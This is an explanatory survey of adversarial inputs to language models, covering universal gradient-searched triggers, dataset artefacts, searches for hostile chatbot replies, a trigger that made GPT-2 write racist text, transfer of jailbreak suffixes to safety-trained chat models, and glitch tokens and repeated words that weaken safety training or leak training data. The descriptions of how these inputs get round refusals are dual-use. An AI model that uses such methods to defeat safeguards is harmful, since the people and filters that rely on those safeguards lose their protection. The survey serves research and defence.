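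The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate, which becomes less plausible as the new embedding gets further from the old one. A word at (−10, 5) would score −20, but the loss can't fall below zero, so it can't drop by 20 unless it started at 20 or more. The search therefore uses the estimate only to draw up a shortlist. For sentiment, Wallace and colleagues took the 20 best candidates at each position, ran the model on the batch with each one, and kept the word with the lowest actual loss. For a three-word trigger and a vocabulary of 15,000 words, the shortlists reduce the number of runs per round from 45,000 to 60.

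The search moves through the string from left to right, then repeats with a new batch until the trigger stops changing. For question answering, it uses a beam search, like the one Feng and colleagues added to input reduction, and keeps the five best strings after each position instead of one. This made the question-answering triggers much more effective but hardly helped with classifiers. Restarting the search from other strings produced triggers with a similar loss, which suggests that a model has many effective triggers.

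### What the triggers did

When searching for sentiment triggers, Wallace and colleagues excluded words with an obvious sentiment, since a model could reasonably change its answer if a review began with "terrible". The search still found "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on favourable reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. On unfavourable reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers were much more effective, with one word lowering accuracy on favourable reviews to 46% and ten words lowering it to 13%.

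Those classifiers were recurrent networks, but pre-trained Transformers had the same weakness. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) attacked DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Five words lowered its accuracy on favourable reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%. They don't mention excluding sentiment words, and allowing such words makes the attack much easier. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues allowed them when they repeated the sentiment experiment in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, and writing "bad bad bad" in front of favourable reviews lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 37.8%.

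Wallace and colleagues made natural language inference models misclassify almost all entailment pairs by adding one word to the start of the hypothesis. They chose the word using gradients from two models, one of which was ESIM, a recurrent network. Adding "nobody" reduced ESIM's accuracy on these pairs from 89.49% to 0.03%. It also reduced the accuracy of a third model, whose gradients they had not used, from 90.88% to 0.50%. Even adding "championship" reduced ESIM's accuracy to 0.83%. Contradiction pairs were much less affected. The most effective word, "joyously", lowered ESIM's accuracy on them only from 86.31% to 73.31%.

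Some of these changes may not be errors. If a photo caption describes two men playing football, "two men are playing" follows from it, but "joyously two men are playing" arguably doesn't, because the caption doesn't describe their mood, and "neutral" would then be the right label. Putting "nobody" in front of a complete sentence makes it ungrammatical, but a reader might take the result as a denial. Wallace and colleagues don't report asking people to label the altered pairs, so it is unclear how much of the drop in accuracy reflects real mistakes. The results for "championship" are hard to defend in this way, because the word has no plausible connection to most of the sentences.

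Question answering has no fixed labels to target, so Wallace and colleagues put a wrong answer inside the trigger. For "where" questions, they fixed the words "new york" and let the search choose the surrounding words. One result was "; into where : new york where people where where". They placed the trigger before the passage for every "where" question in SQuAD's development set, because the test set is hidden, and counted a success only when the model selected exactly "new york". The planted answer was "donald trump" for "who" questions and "january 2014" for "when" questions. For "why" questions, it was a phrase about killing Americans that never appears in SQuAD.

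They built these triggers with the gradients of BiDAF, a question-answering network from 2017. On that model the triggers succeeded on 31.6% of "why" questions, 44.0% of "when" questions, 46.7% of "where" questions and 48.3% of "who" questions. The 72% given for "why" questions in the paper's abstract comes from a different model and a shorter trigger. The original "why" trigger succeeded on 49.7% of questions when they tried it on a version of BiDAF with ELMo embeddings, which depend on the surrounding words. They then removed tokens such as punctuation, querying the ELMo model to see which removals helped, and the success rate rose to 72.9%. This was 113 of the 155 "why" questions in the test, compared with 49 on the model they had originally attacked. The "who" trigger, shortened in the same way, succeeded on only 9.47% of questions on the ELMo model.

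### Ordinary words in a biased dataset

The word "nobody" affects inference models because it nearly always appears in contradictions in SNLI. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed how often such habits of wording reveal the label. A simple classifier trained on the hypotheses without the premises chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI pairs, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. The same method scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MNLI test sets.

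These clues, which researchers call annotation artefacts, come from shortcuts that the online workers took when they wrote the hypotheses. For entailment, many replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a detail that the photo didn't show. For a contradiction, they could deny something or say that people were sleeping when the caption described an activity. "Cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many photos showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment.

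Gururangan and colleagues measured the connection between a word *w* and a label *c* by pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. An unrelated pair therefore scores zero. With three equally common labels, a word that appears only in contradictions scores log 3, or about 1.10, which is the maximum. *HypoNLI* (2020) reports that 99.7% of hypotheses containing "Nobody" are contradictions, so its score would be almost as high as possible. (Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before calculating, to stop very rare words from topping the list.)

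Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI by this measure and checked where their triggers fell. "Nobody" came first for contradiction. All ten of the triggers they list for contradiction were in the top 3% of words for that label, and eight of the ten for neutral were in the top 2%. The explanation fits entailment less well, though triggers aimed at entailment rarely worked anyway. Only five of the ten for entailment were in the top 5%, and "conspicuous" was in the bottom quarter.

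Words with high scores for contradiction can also work as triggers, so some triggers can be found without a search, by counting words in the dataset. When Wallace and colleagues put such words in front of entailment hypotheses, "no" reduced one model's accuracy to 2.26%, "tv" to 1.45% and "naked" to 3.77%.

A different regularity in SNLI probably explains why entailment pairs are easy to disturb and contradictions are hard to turn into entailments. Many workers wrote an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model can therefore learn to treat word overlap as a sign of entailment. A fixed trigger can't increase the overlap with every premise, as Wallace and colleagues point out, but almost any unusual word will reduce it. This would explain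 how Arockiaraj and colleagues lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0% to 19.6% with the hand-picked word "spaghetti". Word overlap is a sensible cue up to a point, since a hypothesis that mentions spaghetti usually doesn't follow from a caption that doesn't mention it.

The models may still have used more than artefacts. ESIM scored 71.3% on the harder test pairs, which Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong, compared with 92.6% on the easier ones. It had learned something about the relation between the two sentences, but "nobody" was apparently strong enough evidence to override that knowledge.

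Deleting the offending examples can replace one bias with another. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes the word a sign of the neutral and entailment labels. Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem either. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the same instructions as the SNLI workers. BERT classifiers that saw only the resulting hypotheses scored between 86% and 96%, compared with 72% for hypotheses written by people. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions.

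Another approach changes the training instead of the data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives less weight to examples full of artefacts. Leaving this method out lowered SNLI accuracy by only 0.20 percentage points. But accuracy on the normal test set is a poor measure of the method's success, because that set contains the same artefacts and a model gains little there by ignoring them.

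### Planted answers of the right type

SQuAD triggers also contain suggestive words, such as "because" in the trigger for "why" questions. Wallace and colleagues checked whether word association could explain these triggers too. They collected the four tokens before and after every correct answer and calculated which ones were associated with each type of question. "Because" ranked first among the tokens before answers to "why" questions. But one "who" trigger contains "how", which never appears in the four tokens before the answer to a "who" question.

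They then built triggers from association alone, filling the places around the planted answer with words picked at random from the ten most strongly associated. The table compares the best of 20 attempts with the planted answer by itself and with the optimised trigger. The last column gives the success rate when they also cut the question down to its question word, so "when was the battle?" became "when?". All figures are for BiDAF.

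| Question type | Planted answer alone | With associated words | With optimised words | Optimised, question word only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 96.0% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% | 100% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% | 100% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% | 100% |

Associated words helped with "who" questions but added little or nothing for the other types. The optimised words did far better, so association can't be the main explanation.

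The last column suggests a better explanation. BiDAF seems to select text that fits the type of question, such as a place for "where", and that has words around it marking it as an answer. When the question is only "where?", the model has little other information to use, and the trigger succeeds every time. With the complete question, it succeeds less than half the time, presumably because the other words often point to the real answer. The model therefore uses more than the question word, but often not enough to keep it from choosing an irrelevant place name. This looks like the same weakness as in Feng and colleagues' Broncos example, where the model still chose a place after the team's name was removed from the question.

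The particular answer matters less than its type. When Wallace and colleagues replaced "new york" with "los angeles" and kept the surrounding words, the trigger succeeded on 49.2% of "where" questions, slightly more than before. In the same test, "april 2015" succeeded on 45.3% of "when" questions.

Word order mattered more for these triggers than for the classifiers that accepted scrambled sentences. When Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words around the planted answer, the average success rate fell from 42.9% to 34.8% for one "where" trigger and from 31.6% to 1.7% for the "why" trigger. In the "why" trigger, all the chosen words come before the planted answer, so "because" may need to be close to it. Moving that trigger to the end of the passage raised its success rate from 31.6% to 37.4%, but the same move lowered a "when" trigger's rate from 39.4% to 13.9%.

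### Does a trigger stand in for meaningful text?

Subhash and colleagues proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on a particular dataset. A model represents text as points in a space with many dimensions, and texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. They suggest that the search finds a string whose point lies among those of the texts the researchers want the model to produce. The string looks like gibberish to people, but the model would process it much like a meaningful sentence on the same subject. On this view, longer triggers work better because they can capture more of the meaning.

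They tested the idea on the text generator GPT-2, for which Wallace and colleagues had also built a trigger. They compared ten groups of sentences, including versions of the trigger, the texts it was meant to imitate, similar texts not used in the search, and sentences on unrelated subjects such as climate change. GPT-2's last layer produces 768 numbers for every token, and they averaged these across the tokens in each sentence. They then reduced the 768 dimensions to between 3 and 250 with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. On average, the trigger lay closest to the texts it was meant to imitate and to the similar ones.

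Triggers on two other topics, vaccination and the flat Earth, gave partly similar results. They were close to the intended texts, but also to sentences arguing the opposite. GPT-2 sometimes generated text opposing the intended view, which is consistent with the idea that these triggers captured the topic but not the opinion.

The evidence is suggestive but weak. The triggers contained recognisable words about their topics, and those words alone might have placed them near other sentences on the same topics. Subhash and colleagues also warn that reducing the dimensions can give an incomplete picture.

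They left sentiment classifiers for later work, so the geometric explanation remains untested on the triggers discussed here. A good test would be whether the trigger by itself lies near unfavourable reviews, especially in earlier layers. Showing that a favourable review with a trigger ends up among unfavourable ones in the last layer wouldn't be enough, because the classifier computes its negative label from that layer. Subhash and colleagues did examine DistilBERT's attention to the trigger words during sentiment analysis, but found no conclusive evidence that it was disproportionate.

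Wallace and colleagues' analysis covers only inference and question answering, so "zoning tapping fiennes" still lacks a good explanation. Dataset bias may explain part of the opposite trigger, because Arockiaraj and colleagues found that "comedy" was one of the three most frequent words in favourable reviews, after removing common words such as "film". The words in "zoning tapping fiennes" are rare in the training reviews, so the classifier may have learned their effect from a few examples. If that guess is right, this trigger is also a product of the dataset.

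### Can a filter catch the gibberish?

A system could simply reject text that begins with nonsense. Song, Yu and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, calculated that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" appear 14 times on average in the film-review dataset, while the words of normal reviews average 6,700. A filter based on word frequency would catch the string easily. (It might also reject misspelled reviews from ordinary users.)

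They therefore searched for triggers that look more like English. They used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase, rather than replacing words one at a time. They changed the numbers in the direction that increased the classifier's loss on the correct label, but kept them close to their starting values because larger changes tend to produce gibberish. They repeated this from 256 starting points, then chose the phrase that best combined low classifier accuracy with low GPT-2 loss, which tends to be lower for fluent text.

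The table gives the classifiers' accuracy with three-word triggers. Each random string is the most damaging of 256 word sequences drawn at random.

| Inputs | No trigger | Best random string | Gradient search over words | Natural-looking trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable reviews | 89.00% | 49.17% | 18.92% | 43.01% |
| Unfavourable reviews | 82.57% | 32.79% | 9.10% | 19.96% |
| Entailment pairs | 89.76% | 0.36% | 0.00% | 0.06% |
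| Neutral pairs | 86.52% | 17.43% | 0.06% | 2.52% |
| Contradiction pairs | 79.83% | 61.48% | 47.20% | 54.56% |

The natural-looking trigger for unfavourable reviews was "combined energy efficiency", and a longer one, "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents", lowered accuracy to 8.55%. On favourable reviews, the natural-looking trigger was only slightly better than the best random string, so natural wording removed most of the gradient search's advantage. On entailment pairs, the search was hardly necessary, which agrees with the evidence that almost any foreign word can disturb the classification of such pairs.

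Song and colleagues asked crowd workers whether pieces of text were natural. The workers said yes for 44.27% of texts with a natural-looking trigger, 22.84% of texts with a trigger from the ordinary gradient search, and 83.11% of untouched texts. People would therefore still notice many natural-looking triggers, but automatic checks could miss more of them. On SNLI, eight-word natural-looking triggers had a lower loss under GPT-2 than the original hypotheses, so a filter that rejects high-loss text would let them through.

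The triggers that Song and colleagues built on a recurrent network also worked on BERT, a stronger classifier. They lowered its accuracy by 13.91 percentage points on positive reviews and 51.19 on negative ones.

But a trigger that makes sense can also change the correct answer. For entailment pairs, the three-word trigger was "he was jailed". This adds a claim to the hypothesis that few photo captions would support, so a careful reader might also stop calling the pair an entailment. Other triggers for inference began "there is no", a denial that contains one of the known artefacts. The sentiment results are more convincing, because "combined energy efficiency" expresses no opinion of a film. The fluent triggers produced by Arockiaraj and colleagues' method are less convincing, because phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" do express an opinion, and a classifier that calls a review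 negative after reading them has not clearly made a mistake.

They tried to defend the classifier by repeatedly searching for new triggers and retraining it on reviews containing them. After 100 rounds, its accuracy on unfavourable reviews with triggers had risen from 3.0% to 48.8%, so it still got about half of them wrong. Retraining did not reduce its accuracy on normal reviews, which went from 82.5% to 83.9%.

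Fixed strings can still mislead new systems. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) reports suffixes that flipped a commercial model's correct answers on 114 of 264 held-out documents (43%) across nine classification datasets.

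## How can nonsense input make a text generator produce disturbing text?

A text generator can write almost anything, including threats and abuse, whereas the worst a trigger can do to a classifier is make it choose the wrong label. In *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, He and Glass (2018) asked whether some input would make even a chatbot trained on friendly conversations insult or threaten its user.

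### Searching for hostile replies

The researchers trained recurrent networks, built much like the older translation systems, to write the next line of a conversation. They used three datasets. Ubuntu contains chat logs of people getting technical help with the Ubuntu operating system, and Switchboard contains recorded telephone calls on set topics. Both are mostly friendly. OpenSubtitles contains film dialogue, with plenty of threats and insults.

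He and Glass wrote 200 replies that a well-behaved chatbot should never give, then extended the list to 1,000 by adding slight variations, such as "oh shut up" for "shut up". A program then searched for an input that would produce each reply. It used gradients to shortlist replacement words, much as Wallace and colleagues later did, but ran a separate search for each reply.

The researchers counted success, which they called a hit, in several ways. The most demanding test used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next word, and required it to write exactly the listed reply. Chatbots often pick words at random in proportion to their probabilities instead, because greedy replies are dull. For that case, He and Glass looked at how probable the reply was. If $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the tokens of the reply and *x* is the input, the model scores a hit when

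$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x) \;\ge\; T$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$, and *T* is the model's average on the real replies in its test conversations. A hostile reply therefore counts if its words are, on average, at least as probable as those of a real reply. A stricter version requires every word to reach *T*. Since the search usually produced ungrammatical inputs, He and Glass also ran it with the condition that a separate language model find the input about as probable as normal text.

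The table gives the share of the 1,000 replies for which the search found an input. The figures are for the version of the network with attention, which lets it focus on different input words as it writes.

| Training conversations | Greedy decoding, any input | Average word, any input | Average word, natural input | Every word, natural input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 0% | 57.7% | 49.2% | 10.2% |
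| Switchboard | 0% | 20.8% | 19.6% | 0% |
| OpenSubtitles | 6.6% | 73.5% | 60.8% | 9.8% |

The zeros for greedy decoding are good evidence that the two friendlier models were hard to push into producing disturbing text this way. On the Ubuntu model, the same search found an input for 82.8% of a list of ordinary replies, so it usually succeeded when a suitable input existed. It failed on all 500 random word sequences that He and Glass tried as targets, by every measure and on every dataset, so it could steer the models only towards text that resembled their training data.

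The hits based on average probability are less alarming than they sound. For the Ubuntu model, the threshold is about one in 51 per token. The reply "i will kill you" has five tokens, including the end marker, so it could count as a hit with a probability of about one in 340 million. Real replies of that length are often just as improbable, because so many replies are possible. The model is more likely to produce some hostile reply than a particular one, but the hit rates don't measure how likely that is.

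That threat shows how a model can learn hostility from harmless text. Ubuntu users often discuss "killing" a process (stopping a program), and they joke that someone's mother might kill them for wiping her computer. The model generalised from such sentences without learning that these threats are jokes only in certain contexts. More than 70% of the Ubuntu replies that passed the strictest probability test appeared nowhere in the training data, not even as part of a longer sentence.

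He and Glass concluded that models learn what to say during training but never what not to say. Feng and colleagues had similarly attributed overconfidence on shortened questions to cases that training leaves out. However, some of the listed replies, such as "what is your password" and "i do n't want to help", are suspicious or unhelpful but hardly abusive.

### A trigger for racist text

Wallace and colleagues also searched for a universal trigger for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which continues whatever text it receives. They aimed for a kind of content, racist statements, rather than one fixed sentence, because a good generator writes a grammatical continuation of the user's text, which will differ from one text to the next.

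At first they used racist tweets as examples of the desired output and other tweets as examples of what users might write. They later found that thirty racist statements of their own, averaging ten words, worked about as well, even when they left the users' text out of the search. The search minimised the following sum, averaged over the thirty statements:

$$\sum_{i} \log\big(1 - p(y_i \mid t_{\mathrm{adv}},\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\big)$$

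Here $t_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the trigger and $y_i$ is the *i*-th token of a statement. The sum falls as the statement's tokens become more probable, but it weights them differently from the usual loss, −log *p*. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 lowers the usual loss by 4.6 but the sum by only 0.01. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the usual loss by 0.6 and the sum by 1.6. The search therefore reduces the sum most by raising the probability of tokens that are already fairly likely, and ignoring the rest has little effect. That seems reasonable when the exact wording of the output doesn't matter.

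The resulting trigger is six sub-word tokens long. It looks like a jumble of capital letters and run-together words and ends with a word for a racial group. Some of the passages GPT-2 wrote after it make hateful generalisations about several ethnic groups. Others are sexual or abusive, or read like garbled political speeches.

Wallace and colleagues generated 100 passages with the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, and 100 more with a 345-million-parameter version that the search had not used. They then gave each passage one of four labels.

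| Label | GPT-2, 117 million | GPT-2, 345 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly racist | 63% | 58% |
| About race but not offensive | 20% | 18% |
| Offensive but not racist | 25% | 21% |
| Neither | 2% | 3% |

They describe 98% of the passages in the first column as racial, offensive or both, which includes passages that mention race inoffensively. The column also adds up to 110%, although every passage had only one label, so at least one of its figures must be wrong. If only one is wrong, the share of passages that were racist or otherwise offensive was either 78% or 88%. For the larger model, whose figures do add up, that share was 79%.

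The word for a racial group was not enough to cause this, since only 2% of 100 passages were explicitly racist when it was the whole input. When Wallace and colleagues replaced it in the trigger with words for other groups, GPT-2 still wrote hateful text. The sample of 100 passages for the full trigger is small, but the true rate is plausibly between about 53% and 72%, and even the low end is far above 2%.

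The judging is a weakness, because the researchers labelled the passages themselves and acknowledge that such decisions are highly subjective. A more serious problem is that all 100 passages came from the trigger alone, with no user's text after it, so the claim that the trigger works in front of any text rests on a few published examples and an online demonstration that readers could try. The comparison with a single word is also weak, because an openly hostile sentence in plain English might have produced just as much racist text. In that case, the nonsense would matter mainly because it is harder for a person or a filter to recognise.

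GPT-2 had learned to continue text from the web, some of which is racist, and it also had no safety training to discourage it from producing similar text. The trigger probably made the model more likely to use material it had already learned. This would fit the later finding by Subhash and colleagues that the trigger lies close to the texts it was meant to imitate in GPT-2's internal representation.

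### Do such strings work on chat models?

In 2023, Zou and colleagues adapted the method to chat models with safety training and showed that optimised strings could make them comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. They also reported that strings built on some models worked on others, including commercial ones. If that were generally true, someone could build a string on a small open model and use it against almost any other model.

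*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested this on 13 open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. It measured how much a string increased the share of harmful requests that a model answered harmfully, using another model to judge the answers. The increase matters because some models answer a few such requests without any string.

They first rebuilt strings using the combinations of models whose strings had transferred best for Zou and colleagues. Some strings worked on MPT-7B-Chat or Guanaco-7B, but the average increase in harmful answers was zero on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma and Llama 2. Strings built on that Llama 2 model did not work on the 13-billion-parameter version, and strings built on the larger version did not work on the smaller one. Even on the larger version itself, strings built directly on it increased harmful answers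 by an average of only 4 percentage points.

The models differed mainly in their safety training. Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling had undergone preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour answers that people or other models have rated more highly. The others had only learned to imitate example conversations, a method called supervised fine-tuning. On harmful requests without an added string, several of these other models looked almost as safe as the first three.

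| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers to plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Preference optimisation | 0.00% |
| Starling-7B-β | Preference optimisation | 1.02% |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Fine-tuning on Llama2-7B-Chat's answers | 0.20% |
| Saferpaca-7B | Fine-tuning with a few hundred safety examples | 2.10% |
| SelfAlign-7B | Fine-tuning on examples written by a model under guidelines | 4.81% |
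| Vicuna-7B | Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers | 12.02% |

The search for optimised strings succeeded on the four fine-tuned models within its first few steps. It took much longer on the two preference-optimised models, which gave fewer harmful answers in the end. Meade and colleagues made DistilLlama2 by training the basic Llama 2 model on the chat version's answers. It learned to refuse about as often as the chat version, but it did not keep refusing when a strange string followed the request. A low rate of harmful answers to ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence of how a model will react to optimised ones.

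Strings that worked on a fine-tuned model also worked on new requests. Meade and colleagues built the strings with 25 requests and tested them on others, including requests for hate speech, which the 25 did not cover. The strings worked less well on one of the five sets of requests.

These results don't prove that preference optimisation itself makes models robust. Llama2-7B-Chat and three of the fine-tuned models started from the same base model, but the developers of the chat version probably gave it far more safety training of every kind. GPT-3.5 is also an exception, because it had gone through preference optimisation, yet Meade and colleagues confirmed that strings built using other models worked on it. GPT-4 was mostly unaffected. GPT-3.5 may have been vulnerable because Vicuna, the main model used to build those strings, was trained on ChatGPT's answers and may have shared some of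 its weaknesses.

Meade and colleagues used only one search method and ran each search for at most 24 hours. They claim only that this method does not reliably find strings that transfer to the robust models, not that no such strings exist. In 2025, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif found that the strings that work on the widest range of requests also most strongly dominate a model's processing just before it begins its answer.

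### Tokens that models hardly saw in training

Some odd inputs, such as glitch tokens, don't require a search. A glitch token is an entry in a model's vocabulary that makes the model behave strangely, usually because it hardly ever appeared in the training text. Developers build the vocabulary first, often by merging letter sequences that are common in one collection of text, and then train the model on text that may be quite different. A string that is common in the first collection but rare in the second gets its own token, but training hardly adjusts that token's embedding.

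Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins made the problem widely known in early 2023. While examining the embeddings of OpenAI's models, they noticed a group of strange tokens, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat the name, it answered "distribute".

Newer models have milder versions of the problem. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome", a single glitch token in one model. When the user wrote "fort awesome", the model correctly described a library of icons for websites. Without the space, it described a game about building forts. A person would barely notice the missing space, but it changed the model's input embeddings entirely.

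Researchers look for glitch tokens by giving a model simple tasks that depend on the exact string. Tang and colleagues asked ten open models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it out, and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. Between 11.86% and 19.50% of each vocabulary met this definition.

The definition is much broader than the original idea. A model processes a token as one unit, so it may miscount the letters of a word it otherwise understands well. Depending on the model, 15% to 29% of the detected tokens failed only the counting task. The models failed to repeat or spell the others correctly, which is a more serious sign, although many of those tokens probably cause no trouble in ordinary sentences.

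A different approach looks for suspicious tokens without running the model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) analyses the table of numbers that converts a model's final internal state into a score for every token. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, this method picked out a Chinese token that users had already reported as a glitch token. The method needs little computation, but finding one known case doesn't show how many others it would miss or how many normal tokens it would flag.

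### Can developers repair glitch tokens?

The obvious way to repair a glitch token is to stop the software from producing it, so that the model receives the same string in smaller, more familiar pieces. Tang and colleagues tried this by deleting the merging rules that create glitch tokens. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, this repaired 36.82% of the 22,026 glitch tokens (about 8,100) but broke 9.73% of the 106,230 normal tokens (about 10,300), so the model ended up with more glitch tokens than before.

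This is because longer tokens are built from shorter ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, another open model, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but it is also a step in building the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the rule for the fragment, the whole word splits into three pieces, and the model fails the tests on it. This is probably also why the fragment is a glitch token. In ordinary text it nearly always becomes part of the longer word, so it seldom reaches the model alone.

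GlitchPatch avoids the damage by leaving all the rules in place. For each glitch token, it looks for other ways to divide the same string into normal tokens, tests the most promising ones on the model, and stores the best. When the glitch token appears in a user's text, the software replaces it with the stored pieces. It leaves all other tokens unchanged, so the repair cannot break them. The table compares GlitchPatch with three earlier methods that change the inside of the model.

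| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired (average of ten models) |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Internal values while the model is running | 24.63% |
| GlitchEdit | The embeddings of the glitch tokens | 58.39% |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a small trained component | 70.73% |
| GlitchPatch | How the software divides the text | 85.10% |

This comparison favors GlitchPatch because it chooses replacements by testing them on repetition, spelling and counting, the same tasks used to decide whether a token counts as repaired. Only the wording of the prompts differed. Results on other tasks are more convincing. On questions about names, exact copying and completing names in computer code, all containing glitch tokens, GlitchPatch raised average accuracy across five models from 45.2% to 67.8%. The best earlier method reached 57.9%.

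Glitch tokens can also weaken safety training. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. GlitchPatch, which divided the same text into different tokens, reduced the figure to 6.1%, so the unfamiliar tokens appear to have caused most of the unsafe answers. One explanation is that models learn to refuse harmful requests written in familiar tokens, and an unfamiliar token makes a request less similar to those they learned from, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

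Some glitch tokens have no replacement. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of them cannot be divided into normal tokens, mostly because they are already very short. The stored replacements also work for only one version of a model, so developers have to repeat the search after further training. Tang and colleagues cite user reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but these reports are weaker evidence than their own tests of every token in the open models.

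### When a model has to repeat one word

Ordinary words can also trigger unwanted output. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word many times and found that it could drift into unrelated text. Some of this text was memorised training data, which the model's safety training should have kept it from reciting. Even inoffensive text can be a problem in this case, because training data can contain private information.

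Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, trace the drift to a feature called the attention sink. Nearly all large language models use a network design called the Transformer, in which each attention head weights the earlier tokens using softmax. Softmax makes the weights add up to one, even if none of the tokens is relevant. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, describe a common explanation that the head puts its spare weight on a token that carries little information, usually the first one in the text, and that token becomes the sink.

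To use the first token this way, a model must be able to recognise it. Yona and colleagues found that Llama 2 does so in its first attention layer, where the heads mostly attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so the heads can attend only to the token itself, which gives it a distinctive internal representation. In a later layer, a few neurons respond to that representation by adding very large numbers to it, and these cause the layers that follow to attend to the first token.

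A long run of identical tokens confuses this system. A head's output is the weighted average of a list of numbers, $v_j$, that it computes from each token. Suppose a short prefix comes before many copies of one word. In the first layer, all the copies have the same *v*, so the output for the last copy is

$$\sum_j a_j v_j = (1 - \varepsilon)\,v + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{prefix}} a_j v_j$$

where $a_j$ is the weight on token *j* and ε is the total weight on the prefix. If the word stood alone at the start of a text, its output would be exactly *v*. With more and more copies, ε shrinks towards zero and the two outputs become almost the same. If a head gave every token equal weight, for example, a prefix of 5 tokens would have only about 1% of the total after 500 copies. Information about position does not help, because in these models it affects the weights but not *v*, and it makes no difference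 how the weight is divided among identical copies.

The model therefore treats each repeated word as if it were the first token, and each becomes a sink. Yona and colleagues tested this by switching off the responsible neurons (two in Llama 2). The unusually large numbers shrank for both the first token and the repeated ones, which is good evidence that both depend on the same mechanism. A sink appeared after about 450 repetitions in Llama 1, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in a Mistral model and 4,000 in Llama 3.

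They then changed the model so that these neurons could respond strongly only to the first token. In one example, the original Llama 1 stopped repeating "poem" and began a looping essay about the United States in the nineteenth century. They report that the change prevents such drift. It had little effect on other abilities: scores on five standard tests changed by between −1.83 and +0.97 percentage points across three models. A filter that blocks repeated words would be less reliable, because some combinations of different tokens produce the same large numbers.

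The account explains why the model's processing goes wrong better than it explains what the model then writes. Repeating some words, such as "dust", created no sink in Llama 2, and Yona and colleagues don't know why. The way the first layer recognises the first token was also specific to Llama 2, although the other models had similar neurons. Most importantly, the mechanism doesn't explain why a model whose processing has gone wrong should reproduce its training data and not some other text.

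The model may behave as if it were at the start of a new document, and so produce the sort of text it was originally trained on. That would explain why it stops following the user's instruction, but not why the new text is memorised word for word.

Yona and colleagues' own evidence of leaked training data is also weak. They gave 50 repetitions of "as" to Pythia-12B, a model whose training data is public, and it wrote a passage about 3D printing. The training data includes a website with a similar explanation. The two passages describe the same steps but share very little wording, so the model may have learned how 3D printing works rather than memorized the website's text.

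## Do language models make sense of prompts that people cannot read?

The kind of search that made GPT-2 write hateful text can also look for prompts that produce harmless text. Researchers have used it to find gibberish that makes a model explain how stars form or write a particular sentence about a street in Minneapolis. Safety training hardly matters in these cases, so they show more clearly what a model does with a string that people can't read.

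### Prompts with evil twins

Melamed and colleagues, who produced the garbled request about aerating soil, asked whether people have to be able to understand a prompt for it to work. To compare two prompts, they ignored the wording and looked at the responses. After any prompt, a model gives each possible response some probability. Two prompts do the same job if they lead to nearly the same probabilities, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the probabilities are:

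$$d_{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big]$$

Here $p^*$ is the original prompt, *p* is the candidate, and *d* is a response the model generates from the original. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

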